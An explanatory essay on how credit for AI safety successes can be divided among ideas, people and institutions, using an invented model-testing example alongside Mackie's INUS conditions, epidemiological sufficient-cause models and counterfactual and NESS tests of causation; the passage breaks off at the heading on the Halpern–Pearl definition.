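# Splitting credit for AI safety outcomes among ideas, people and institutions when their effects interact

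## What it means to divide credit for an AI safety outcome

Dividing credit for an outcome means saying how much of it each cause accounts for. AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, and its successes seldom have one cause. Suppose a company starts testing its models for dangerous capabilities before it releases them. Somebody had devised a test, particular researchers knew how to run it and argued for it inside the company, and a government office asked to see the results. Causes like these usually depend on one another. A test is little use to a company, for example, if nobody there can run it. If each cause supplied its own portion of the result regardless of the others, it would be simple to say which did the most. When they interact, several different numbers could each be called the "contribution" of one cause.

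The causes in such stories fall into three channels: ideas (I), people (P) and institutions (N). Ideas are methods, concepts and arguments that an outsider could learn by reading. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training technique in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, traces the technique from a 2016 list of research problems, through a 2017 paper, to its current use as the standard way of tuning commercial language models.

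The people channel covers particular individuals and the skill, effort and connections that would leave with them. Chris Olah, for example, published the "Circuits" articles of 2020, which the same history treats as the start of mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network compute), and then co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Institutions are organisations that have a budget and a mandate and can outlast their current staff, such as the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which began work in 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Olah's career shows how easily the channels overlap, since it involves an idea, a person and, before long, an institution.

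### Who wants to know

Funders have the most practical interest in dividing credit. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, argues that the field already has more good ideas than governments and companies will use. It quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who used to expect that the problem would need deep new insights. He now thinks that some 40 fairly easy measures would take care of much of it, and that companies have the time or willingness to adopt far fewer measures than he once hoped. The essay estimates that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and it asks funders to stop turning down governance projects as redundant. Its author acknowledges a conflict of interest, since the think tank does the kind of work that funders are being asked to support.

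A February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders gave partly similar results. The respondents were attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. They broadly agreed that talent is the binding constraint on the field, which is a claim about people. But their top choices for sub-fields that should get significantly more resources all involved dealing with institutions. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth of 14 options. Readers objected that the organisers had drawn on a fairly narrow cluster of opinion, and the objection seems fair. The answers also concern where additional money would do the most good, which could be a different channel from the one that has contributed most so far.

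Someone choosing a career faces the same question at a smaller scale when deciding whether to work on new methods, become the experienced person an organisation cannot find, or build an organisation.

Historians want to assign credit simply to understand what happened. *A genealogy of AI safety* tests the story that a few philosophers raised the alarm and large language models later brought in the researchers. It covers 323 events, 129 actors and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026. Work on foundations and strategy falls from 67% of the recorded events in the years to 2013 to 6% in the years from 2024, while technical safety rises to about 60%. Such counts are a poor guide to credit. Interpretability received about $1 million of the roughly $764 million in grants that the history itemises, while papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. It would get almost no credit if judged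 by funding, but a good deal if judged by papers. Both figures measure activity, whereas a claim about contribution requires evidence of what the field would look like if nobody had pursued interpretability, which neither figure provides.

### Effects that add up and effects that do not

Physics has a case where credit can be divided cleanly. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. One law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and Newton's F = ma converts each force into an acceleration. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate the particle at 6 metres per second squared and electricity alone at 2, in the same direction. Together they accelerate it at 8. Without gravity the acceleration would fall by 6, which is the amount gravity would produce by itself. Each force's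 contribution therefore equals the difference it made, and gravity accounts for three quarters of the acceleration.

Effects like these are additive, meaning the joint result equals the sum of what each cause would have produced alone. When the joint result differs from that sum, the difference is the interaction. Causes are complements when the interaction is positive, as with a test and a person able to run it, and substitutes when it is negative, as with two offices that can each enforce the same rule. The second office adds little once the first is enforcing the rule.

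Here is a fictional case with both. The outcome is how thoroughly AI companies test new models for dangerous capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 100. The idea is a good testing method, the people are a group of skilled and persistent researchers, and the institution is a government testing office. An outcome table lists a made-up score for each of the eight combinations of channels.

| Channels present | Score | Do companies adopt the measure? (score of 60 or more) |
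|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| I | 10 | No |
| P | 20 | No |
| N | 0 | No |
| I + P | 70 | Yes |
| I + N | 60 | Yes |
| P + N | 30 | No |
| I + P + N | 100 | Yes |

It is easy to imagine a case that fits these numbers. A published method that nobody champions gets a little use (10). Good researchers without a method improvise something (20). An office with neither achieves nothing. Good researchers with the method achieve much more (70), as does an office with the method and ordinary staff (60). Each row assumes that nothing else would replace a missing channel, which is a large assumption in real cases.

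A channel's but-for impact, which evaluators also call its counterfactual impact, is the actual outcome minus the outcome without that channel but with the others. All three channels were present, so the actual score is 100.

- Ideas: 100 − 30 = 70
- People: 100 − 60 = 40
- Institutions: 100 − 70 = 30

These sum to 140, for an outcome of 100. The effects of each channel alone sum to 10 + 20 + 0 = 30. Neither set of numbers divides the outcome, because neither sums to 100.

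The two sums also rank the three differently. Ideas come first by but-for impact, followed by people and then institutions, but people come ahead of ideas when each is measured by what it does alone. In a preprint, Maxwell and Sober call these comparisons "zeroing-out" a cause and "adding-in" a cause, and prove theorems about when they rank causes differently. So even someone who only wants to know which channel mattered more, without exact shares, has to say which comparison they mean.

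### Where the extra 40 points come from

If one cause alone produces a, another alone produces b, and the two together produce a + b + x, then x is their interaction. Without the first cause, b remains, so the first cause's but-for impact is a + x. Likewise, the second's is b + x. These impacts sum to a + b + 2x, which counts x twice. The effects of each cause acting alone sum to a + b, which leaves x out. The but-for sum is therefore too high when x is positive, as with complements, and too low when x is negative, as with substitutes. When x is zero, both sums are correct.

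Without an institution, ideas and people are strong complements. Ideas alone score 10, people alone score 20, and the two together score 70, so x is 40. Their but-for impacts are 50 for ideas and 60 for people. These add up to 110, which is 40 more than the 70 they score together.

People and institutions are substitutes once the idea exists. The idea alone scores 10. Adding people raises that by 60, adding the office raises it by 50, and adding both raises it by 90, which is 20 less than the sum of the separate gains. The researchers can persuade companies to use a good method without an office, and the office can require it without those particular researchers, so each partly covers for the other. Their but-for impacts, 40 and 30, sum to only 70, although together they added 90. Without the idea, people and the office are mild complements, scoring 20 and 0 separately but 30 together, so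 whether two causes help or replace each other can depend on what else is present.

With all three channels, there is also a three-way interaction. The pairwise interactions are 40 (I and P), 50 (I and N) and 10 (P and N). Adding these to the 30 points that the channels produce alone gives 130, but the actual score is 100, so the three-way interaction must be −30. Removing a channel removes every interaction it is part of, so the but-for sum counts each pairwise interaction twice and the three-way interaction three times, which gives 30 + 2 × 100 − 3 × 30 = 140.

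Each but-for figure is still correct, since the score would have been 70 points lower without the idea. But adding the figures together counts some points more than once. A funder who backs all three channels makes this mistake by totalling the impact from three accurate grant reports. Funding totals can be double-counted too. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists Open Philanthropy, for years the field's main donor, at about $177 million in itemised grants and at about $305 million in annual totals, and warns against adding the two because they describe the same giving. Counting each dollar once solves that problem, but nothing in the outcome shows how to divide the 40 points that ideas and people produce only together, so a rule has to assign them. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which averages what a channel adds over every order in which the channels could arrive.

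Any rule that allocates exactly 100 points must also give at least one channel less than its but-for impact, because those impacts sum to 140. A similar problem arises in liability law. Van Velthoven and Van Wijck's *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* reports that rules charging each party a fraction of the damage from an accident tend to be inefficient when the causes act jointly. A party whose care would have prevented the whole accident, but who expects to pay for only a third of it, has too little reason to be careful. Similarly, an organisation that can claim only a modest share of a success may have too little reason to join in.

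The same arithmetic applies to claims about real AI safety work. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites tentative estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world keeps trying about as hard as it does today, with perhaps ten people in each company working to put safety measures in place, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. The essay attributes most of the drop to political will, partly because it acts directly and partly because it buys time for technical safety work. The second effect is an interaction, since extra time and safety methods would each achieve little without the other, so an advocate of research could claim that part of the drop with as much right. The essay notes that Greenblatt has since reduced his estimate of the drop.

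### Outcomes with no score

Many outcomes that people care about are yes or no, such as whether a law passes. The last column of the table shows a yes/no version of the example, in which companies adopt the measure if the score reaches 60. Adoption then requires the idea together with people, institutions or both.

The idea has a but-for impact of one, because the measure would not have been adopted without it. Without the researchers the measure still passes, at 60, and without the office it still passes, at 70, so people and institutions each have a but-for impact of zero. The three impacts sum to exactly one adoption, as a proper division of credit would, but they leave out the important fact that the measure would have failed if both the researchers and the office had been missing.

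Part of the trouble is that "did most" combines several questions. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons*, a law article on apportioning liability, starts from the observation that "A was a more important cause than B" has multiple meanings. For AI safety outcomes, it helps to separate three questions: whether something was a cause at all, how much difference it made, and what share of the credit it is due. The testing office made no difference to adoption, but the method and the office together were enough for adoption, which is some reason to count the office as a cause.

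The question about difference is itself ambiguous, as *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) shows with the example of a polluted lake. Several people each tip ten litres of toxic liquid into the lake. All of one person's liquid reaches the water, but all except a drop of another's evaporates. One can say that the first person was *more of a cause* of the pollution, or that the first person *caused more of* the pollution. Baron and colleagues deny that causation comes in degrees, and point out that the second description requires only that pollution comes in amounts. That description also works for a score out of 100, at least where effects are additive, but not for a yes/no outcome such as a law's passing, because nobody can cause more of it than somebody else.

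Credit is a further question. In another of their cases, one company director loses a firm a million dollars through mild and common negligence, and a second loses it a hundred thousand through reckless borrowing. The first did more damage, but the second may well deserve more of the blame. For a positive example, they use their own paper, in a case close to the split between ideas and people. They imagine that one co-author had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another put in most of the hours on tasks anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. The paper might not exist without the first author's idea, so the others might owe that author the most gratitude, but they might also think it only fair that the same author does the rewriting.

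## Causes as parts of sufficient sets: INUS conditions

We have to identify a factor as a cause before we can give it a share of the credit, and the but-for test can miss causes. In the yes/no version of the testing example, it misses both the researchers and the government office. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed an account of causation under which both are causes.

### Mackie's house fire

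Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short circuit. The experts know the short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because someone could have knocked over a lighted oil stove instead. They also know it was not sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been nothing flammable nearby or if there had been a sprinkler in the right spot.

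Mackie suggests the experts mean that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions, including the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler, that were jointly sufficient for a fire. The set is a minimal sufficient set because it guarantees a fire but wouldn't if any member were missing. There are other minimal sufficient sets, such as one containing the oil stove. Joining all of them with "or" gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, since a fire starts only if at least one set is complete. Mackie has to assume here that every fire has a cause.

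Mackie calls the short circuit an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set that is *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the fire, hence INUS. The short circuit is insufficient because it needs something to ignite. It is necessary to its set because the flammable material and the missing sprinkler would not start a fire by themselves. The whole set is unnecessary because the stove could have started the fire instead, and it is sufficient because nothing more is needed. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, since a dropped match might have completed the same set, so Mackie requires only that the part be non-redundant, meaning that the rest of the set is not enough without it.

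In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the rest of A's set and Y for all the other sets. Mackie uses the phrase "at least an INUS condition" to include simpler cases where X or Y is empty, such as when A is sufficient by itself.

People can make a claim of this kind without knowing what X and Y contain. Fire investigators can be confident that the short circuit completed some sufficient set without listing the rest of that set (X) or every other way the house could have burned (Y). Much of the history of AI safety rests on claims like this. A historian may have good evidence that a paper helped to change a company's practice and only a rough idea of what else the change required. That is enough to call the paper a cause, but comparing its contribution with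 others requires starting to work out what X and Y contain.

### What counts as background

A complete list of conditions for the fire would be endless. It would have to include, for example, that no nuclear explosion destroyed the Earth a moment after the short circuit. Mackie avoids needing such a list by relating every causal claim to a causal field, the background we hold fixed when we ask what caused something.

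The choice of field can change what counts as the cause. Suppose a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation. The radiation may be the cause if the question is why he has cancer now and did not have it before, but not if the question is why he has cancer when other men with the same exposure do not. Mackie thinks it is generally arbitrary whether a feature goes into the field or among the conditions, as long as it doesn't go in both.

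In the testing example, someone might ask why companies test their models now when they did not five years ago. The new testing method could well be a cause of that change. Someone else might ask why one company runs the tests when its rivals, who have read the same paper, do not. For that question, the method is part of the field, so only people and institutions are left as candidate causes. The two people could agree about every event and still give the method very different amounts of credit.

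### The testing example in sufficient sets

Companies adopt the measure if the score reaches 60. The two minimal sufficient sets are I + P, which scores 70, and I + N, which scores 60. No single channel is enough, and people and institutions without the idea score only 30. All three channels together are sufficient but not minimally so, because the score would still reach 60 without the researchers or without the office.

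The researchers are an INUS condition of adoption. Neither they nor the idea is enough alone, but together they form the set I + P, which is sufficient. That set is not necessary, because companies could also have adopted the measure through I + N. The office is an INUS condition for the same reasons. The idea is one too, but it is also necessary for adoption because it belongs to both sets. Mackie allows an INUS condition to be necessary. The yellow fever virus, for instance, is part of every sufficient set for yellow fever, but it is not sufficient alone because some people are immune.

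So far this describes only what kinds of thing can bring about adoption. According to Mackie, saying that A caused P on a particular occasion usually implies that A was at least an INUS condition of P, that A and the rest of its set were present, and that no sufficient set without A was also complete.

The idea passes this test because both of the complete sets contained it. Mackie gives a similar example from cricket. A team's wicket-keeper (the fielder behind the batsman), who is also a good batsman, gets hurt during a match. He cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute behind the wicket drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury was necessary because it caused both.

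The researchers fail the last part of the test because the idea and the office formed a complete set without them. The office fails because the idea and the researchers formed a complete set without it. Mackie compares such cases to that of a man who dies when two bullets from a firing squad pass through his heart at once. He thinks the ordinary concept of a cause gives no clear answer here, and that people are free to adopt a rule under which each bullet counts. That rule seems better for AI safety outcomes. Without it, the testing method would be the only cause of the adoption, and no one who persuaded or required a company to use it would count as a cause.

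### The same structure in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have used a version of this analysis since the 1970s, when Kenneth Rothman introduced it as the sufficient-component cause model. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) notes that the model corresponds to Mackie's. In this model, a sufficient cause is a complete mechanism that inevitably produces the disease and has no superfluous parts. Its parts are called component causes. Epidemiologists often draw each mechanism as a pie whose slices are the component causes, and a person falls ill when any pie is complete.

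The components need not act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a head injury that permanently affects someone's balance. Many years later, the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are parts of one mechanism. Similarly, a paper can be part of a mechanism even if nobody uses it until a government office opens a decade later.

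A cause looks stronger when the other causes it needs are more common. Rothman and Greenland use the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon's example of yellow shanks, a trait that some strains of fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait is environmental because it follows the diet. Both farmers observed correctly, but each compared birds that shared one of the two causes. Similarly, a good method will appear to explain everything when skilled staff are plentiful but lack a good method, and nothing when everyone has the method but few people can use it.

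### Why the percentages can exceed 100

An attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a particular exposure. It is a but-for impact written as a percentage, so it has the same double-counting problem. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives an example with invented risks of lung cancer.

| Exposure | Cases per 1,000 people |
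|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Asbestos only | 5 |
| Smoking only | 10 |
| Both | 35 |

Among people with both exposures, 1 of the 35 cases would have happened without either. If neither exposure ever protects anyone or blocks the other's effect, asbestos alone accounts for 4 cases, smoking alone for 9, and the remaining 21 require both. Removing smoking would prevent 9 + 21 = 30 cases, or 86%. Removing asbestos would prevent 4 + 21 = 25 cases, or 71%. (The manuscript prints 61%, which appears to be a slip.) The two fractions sum to 157% because each includes the 21 joint cases, although removing both exposures could prevent at most 34 of the 35 cases.

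One example is phenylketonuria, an inherited condition in which the body cannot properly process phenylalanine, a substance in ordinary food. It can cause intellectual disability, but only in someone who has both the genes and a diet containing enough phenylalanine, and a special diet from early life can prevent the harm. Removing either the genes or the phenylalanine in the diet would eliminate every case. MacMahon showed in 1968 that one can legitimately call the disease 100% genetic and 100% environmental. The total percentage attributed to all the causes grows as more component causes are counted, and Rothman and Greenland conclude that it has no upper limit.

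They use this to reject an argument about occupational cancer. A paper that scientists at the US National Institutes of Health circulated in the 1970s proposed that workplace exposures might cause as much as 40% of cancer. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cancer, leaving less than 40% for workplace exposures. The estimate may have been too high, but this argument gives no reason to think so, because a case that needed both smoking and a workplace chemical counts toward both shares, and the shares can therefore total more than 100%. If 70% of a safety success would not have happened but for researchers, it would be the same mistake to conclude that institutions were responsible for at most 30%.

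Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, collects cases in which respected work makes this mistake or invites it. County Health Rankings, a project that scores the health of US counties, assigns 40% to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. The best estimates in Richard Doll and Richard Peto's famous 1981 table of the causes of cancer add up to 97%. They knew that the entries could overlap, and wrote that they hoped nobody would add them together. But people treated the table as a division of 100%, and Peto's revised version in 1985 included a total of "200 or more".

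Krieger also objects to treating the share of *variation* a factor explains as the share of the outcome it causes. A 2015 article by Tomasetti and Vogelstein found that the number of stem cell divisions in a tissue statistically explained about 65% of the differences in cancer risk between tissues. They inferred that only a third was due to environment or inheritance. Krieger quotes a reply by Weinberg and Zaykin, who imagine exposing the whole US population to a chemical that doubles the rate of every cancer. Half of all cancers would then be due to the chemical, but the 65% figure would not change, because every tissue's risk would have risen by the same proportion.

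Her criticism is right about causes that work together, but she is wrong that the fractions for different causes must sum to more than 100%. When causes are substitutes, the total can be less than 100%. If either of two exposures alone would have made someone ill, removing only one prevents nothing, so that person's case counts towards neither fraction, just as adoption is credited to neither the researchers nor the office.

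Krieger recommends estimating what a specific change would do instead of dividing up a total. She cites a study estimating that a $15 minimum wage in New York City would have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths. That estimate can help someone decide whether to raise the wage, without anyone having to work out what else caused those deaths.

The percentages can legitimately sum to 100 if the joint cases get their own category. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a method that assigns weights to classes of causal pies rather than to single exposures. Applied to the asbestos example, this method would give 3% to the background, 11% to asbestos alone, 26% to smoking alone and 60% to the two together. But the pies don't determine how to split the 60% between smoking and asbestos, so they can't settle how much of the credit or blame belongs to smoking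 overall.

### One table, several mechanisms

VanderWeele and Richardson show that every yes/no outcome table fits at least one collection of sufficient causes, and that many tables, including the one for the adoption example, fit several. The simplest collection for that example is the pair already given, I + P and I + N. If the office instead acts only when there are no researchers to persuade the companies, the sets are I + P and "I + N without P". Both collections predict adoption in the same rows of the table, but when all three channels are present, the office requires tests under the first collection and stands by under the second.

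Requiring minimal sets would rule out the second collection, since the idea and the office are enough whether or not the researchers are there. But more than one collection can still remain. In one of VanderWeele and Richardson's examples, the outcome occurs if exactly one of B and C is present, and also if A, B and C are all present. Two of the sets must be "B without C" and "C without B". The case with all three present can be covered by either "A with B" or "A with C", and both are minimal. If the outcome occurs in that case, the table doesn't show whether A worked with B or with C, which is a problem if B and C are two organisations that each want the credit.

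Some facts about mechanisms do follow from the table. VanderWeele and Richardson say that causes have a sufficient cause interaction if *every* collection that fits the table has a set containing them together. The idea and the researchers meet this condition. When there is no office, companies adopt the measure only if both are present, so any collection needs a set containing both to explain adoption in that case. The idea and the office meet it for the same reason. The researchers and the office do not, because the collection of I + P and I + N fits the table without a set containing both.

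All this assumes a complete table for a single case, but real data are usually averages. Pearce and Greenland imagine a group of two people in which each of two exposures alone produces one case of a disease, while both exposures together produce two. The exposures could be working independently, with one person vulnerable only to the first and the other only to the second. But the figures would be the same if either exposure made one person ill and the other person fell ill only from the combination. Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, describes the model as non-identifiable for this sort of reason, and derives limits on how large an interaction could be instead of a single estimate. Similarly, an industry-wide average might not show whether researchers and regulators influence AI companies independently.

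### Objections to Mackie, and a repair

Mackie's definition also admits some conditions that are not causes. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007) retells a standard objection in which a sultan insists that two military horns, on opposite sides of the Bosphorus, sound at exactly the same moment. Each horn calls out the soldiers on its own side, and neither can be heard across the water. Because the horns sound together, the soldiers on the Asian side assemble whenever the European horn sounds. That regularity and the sounding of the European horn are together sufficient for the Asian assembly, and the sounding is a non-redundant part of the set. It is therefore an INUS condition of the Asian assembly by Mackie's definition, even though it did not cause it.

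The problem arises whenever one cause has two effects. Suppose the researchers in the testing example publish an open letter every time they visit a company, and no company reads it. The letter is a reliable sign that the researchers are at work, so "the method exists and the letter appeared" is sufficient for adoption. Anyone who judged causes by such regularities would credit the letter. Mackie suggested that a cause must be linked to its effect by a continuous process, but Strevens reports that Mackie himself admitted that this solution fails in a fully deterministic world.

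A logical trick can also make anything that happened count as a cause of anything else. If a set of facts is sufficient for the sultan's death and includes the fact that someone poisoned his wine, we can replace that fact with two others: that a courtier sneezed, and that either the courtier did not sneeze or someone poisoned the wine. These two facts together imply the poisoning, so the new set is still sufficient. The sneeze is now a non-redundant part of it, and so counts as a cause of the death.

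A further apparent problem is preemption, in which one cause acts and forestalls a backup that would otherwise have acted. In Mackie's example, Smith and Jones commit a crime that their boss would have sent other gang members to commit if they had not. In 1965 Mackie thought that his analysis correctly made Smith and Jones a cause. Strevens reports that Mackie denied this in a later book, and argues that he should have stuck with his definition. A cause only has to be non-redundant in one sufficient set whose members are all true, and one such set describes what Smith and Jones did and leaves out the boss's plans. The other gang members do not qualify in the same way, because a set describing how they would have committed the crime would include the false statement that the boss sent them.

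The INUS test still counts one kind of backup as a cause. Suppose a government office has firmly resolved to impose testing in December, but companies adopt it in June for unrelated reasons, without having heard of the plan. The resolution guaranteed testing by the end of the year, so it was sufficient for that outcome even though it had no influence on it.

Strevens deals with the horns, the sneeze and the resolution by changing what "sufficient" means. On his account, a set of conditions must logically imply the outcome, and each step in the reasoning from the conditions to the outcome must match a real causal link. He calls this causal sufficiency. The three examples no longer count as causes, because no sound travels from the European horn to the Asian soldiers, the sneeze leads to the poisoning only through an artificial "either/or" statement, and the office never acted on its resolution.

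Strevens accepts that his repair gives up Mackie's hope of explaining causation through necessity and sufficiency. He takes the basic causal connections as given and uses Mackie's method to pick out the ones that made a difference. He relies on the laws of physics to supply those connections, and he restricts the theory to deterministic processes. A historian of AI safety has no such laws to consult and will have to rely on evidence about who read a paper, who attended a meeting, or what an official demanded. The repair still seems worth adopting, because the alternative is to credit every open letter that happened to appear at the right time.

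### Why sufficient sets give no shares

INUS status has no degrees, because a thing either is a non-redundant part of a sufficient set or is not. It can establish that the idea, the researchers and the office are all causes, but not how much each contributed. Counting sets does not give reliable shares either. The idea belongs to both sets for adoption, while the researchers and the office belong to one each, which might suggest giving the idea half the credit and the others a quarter each. This treats I + P and I + N as equal, although one scores 70 and the other 60, and the sets themselves depend on where someone draws the line between adoption and non-adoption.

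| Score needed for adoption | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 30 | I + P, I + N, P + N |
| 60 | I + P, I + N |
| 70 | I + P |
| 100 | I + P + N |

At 30, the three channels are interchangeable because any two are enough. At 100, all three are necessary. At 70, the office belongs to no minimal sufficient set, so it is not a cause of adoption, even though it leads companies to test their models more thoroughly, raising the score from 70 to 100.

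## Overdetermination and preemption: when removing a cause changes nothing

In the yes/no version of the testing example, people and institutions each have a but-for impact of zero, although the measure would have failed if both had been missing.

Causes that cover for each other like this are redundant. Philosophers distinguish three ways it can happen, and they matter for credit.

In *symmetric overdetermination*, each cause completes a sufficient set and neither stops the other. For example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it.

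In *preemption*, one cause brings about the outcome and forestalls a backup. The preemption is *early* if the backup stops before the main process has finished. For example, two assassins aim at a dictator, but the second holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. The preemption is *late* if the backup is still under way when the outcome occurs, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle and Billy's equally accurate rock flies through the empty space a moment later.

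*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a real case of redundancy. During a siege in London, three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at the police. He had wounds to the brain, heart and liver, each of which could have killed him. By the but-for test, none of the three shots caused his death.

Redundancy is more likely when sufficient sets share components. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, give an example from epidemiology. Suppose people exposed to a hazard fall ill if they have factor A, and anyone with both B and C falls ill, exposed or not. If 40% of people have each factor, independently of the others, then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of exposed people complete both sets. If the second set instead consists of A and D, the figure is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, because A helps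 to complete both. Attempts to influence AI companies probably overlap a good deal, since different campaigns can rely on the same published method or the same sympathetic executive. In the testing example, both sufficient sets contain the idea.

Philosophers and lawyers have tried to repair the but-for test so that it finds redundant causes. The table shows which of two redundant causes each test identifies.

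| Test | Both act together | Backup stops early | Backup arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Lewis's chains of dependence | Neither | The one that acted | Neither |
| NESS | Both | The one that acted | The one that acted |
| Halpern–Pearl (2015 version) | Each is "part of a cause" | The one that acted | The one that acted |

### Lewis's chains of dependence

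The philosopher David Lewis proposed the best-known repair in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that he started from the but-for test, under which one event *causally depends* on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. He then said that c causes e if a chain of events leads from c to e, with each event depending on the one before.

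This works for the assassins. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the dictator's death depends on it, because the second assassin has already decided not to fire. The bullet's being there depends in turn on the first assassin having taken aim. No such chain runs from the second assassin to the death. The argument requires us to keep the past as it was and imagine the bullet vanishing in mid-air. If we instead reasoned that a missing bullet meant the first assassin never fired, we would have to conclude that the second one did.

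Chains of dependence do not help with late preemption. When Suzy's rock is in the air, Billy's is right behind it, so the bottle would break even if her rock vanished. It would break slightly later, but Lewis rejected treating that as a different event because doing so creates too many causes. For example, if a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, eating dinner first would make the victim's death a different event, and the dinner would count as one of its causes.

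Lewis later suggested comparing Suzy's throw with an identical one on a day when Billy is absent. On that day the breaking depends on her throw, and the process from throw to breaking is the same on both days, so he counted her throw as a cause on both. He came to think this fails when two processes both run to the end but only one has any effect. In his example, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment and the soldiers advance. Soldiers obey the senior officer, so only the major's order makes them advance, though the sergeant's order would have worked if the major had been away.

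In 2000 Lewis tried again, proposing that c influences e if small changes to c would have changed whether, when or how e occurred, and that c causes e if a chain of influence connects them. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have broken differently, but a small change to Billy's throw would have made no difference. The same reasoning handles the major and the sergeant. However, the theory brings back the problem of too many causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Jonathan Bennett's example of December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influenced the fire, but intuitively it caused only the delay. Lewis's theory would count a lobbyist who delayed a safety rule by six months as one of the rule's causes.

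Any account built on causal chains also has trouble with threats that prompt someone to avert them. In an example from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking allowed the hiker to keep walking, so on such an account the boulder is a cause of the continued walk. Similarly, a dangerous flaw in an AI model would be a cause of users' safety if it led an engineer to fix it in time. Lewis accepted conclusions like these, and argued that they seem wrong only because boulders generally stop people from walking.

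He left symmetric overdetermination aside because he thought people had no clear opinion about it. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, reply that almost everyone else does have an opinion and counts both factors as causes. The post-mortem from the siege supports them, since it listed all three gunshot wounds as the causes of death.

### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright calls something a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions, or NESS for short. This resembles Mackie's INUS condition, but unlike Mackie, Wright is willing to say that each of two redundant factors caused the outcome on a particular occasion. He developed the NESS test in 1985 from a 1959 treatise by Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré.

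Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. One sufficient set contains the first fire, the house, oxygen and dry fuel. Another contains the second fire and the same other conditions. Each fire is necessary to its own set, so both are causes. Now suppose the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. The second fire's set requires a house that is still standing, so it is never complete, and only the first fire is a cause.

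Wright and Puppe stress that all the conditions in the set must actually have been met, and that a guarantee of the outcome is not enough. In one of their examples, someone drinks a poison that has no antidote, but an attacker cuts off her head before the poison takes effect. The poison guaranteed her death within hours but did not kill her. This requirement also excludes the office's unused resolution to impose testing, which Mackie's definition wrongly counted as a cause.

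Under the test, something can be a cause even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient alone. If three people vote for a motion that needs two votes, no single vote is necessary or sufficient to pass it. But each vote completes a sufficient pair with either of the others, so all three are causes. The same is true of three funders who each give half the money a project needs.

Unequal contributions are more difficult. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Julie gives Bob a lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half a dose. Julie's dose is sufficient without Jane's, so Dyrkolbotn reads the NESS test as excluding Jane as a cause. He finds this hard to accept, particularly if Jane gives 99% of a lethal dose. Wright's treatment of a parallel case about votes offers a way to include her. He describes the larger contribution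 as "at least" the size of the smaller one. Julie did give Bob at least half a dose, and if a set of conditions includes only that fact about her contribution, it needs Jane's half to be sufficient. His co-author Puppe rejects this approach. Their disagreement bears on whether a small organisation counts as a cause when it campaigns alongside a large one that could have succeeded alone.

Wright has a simpler criterion for decisions. Information contributed to a decision if the decision-maker considered it and it counted in favour. This seems useful for AI safety because a historian can ask a company's leaders which arguments and demands they took into account. However, people do not always remember or admit their reasons.

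One objection to the NESS test is that it assumes we already know how the process works, including which conditions a fire or a regulation needs before it has any effect. Wright and Puppe think every test depends on such knowledge. We cannot work out what would have happened without a cause unless we know something about what leads to what.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

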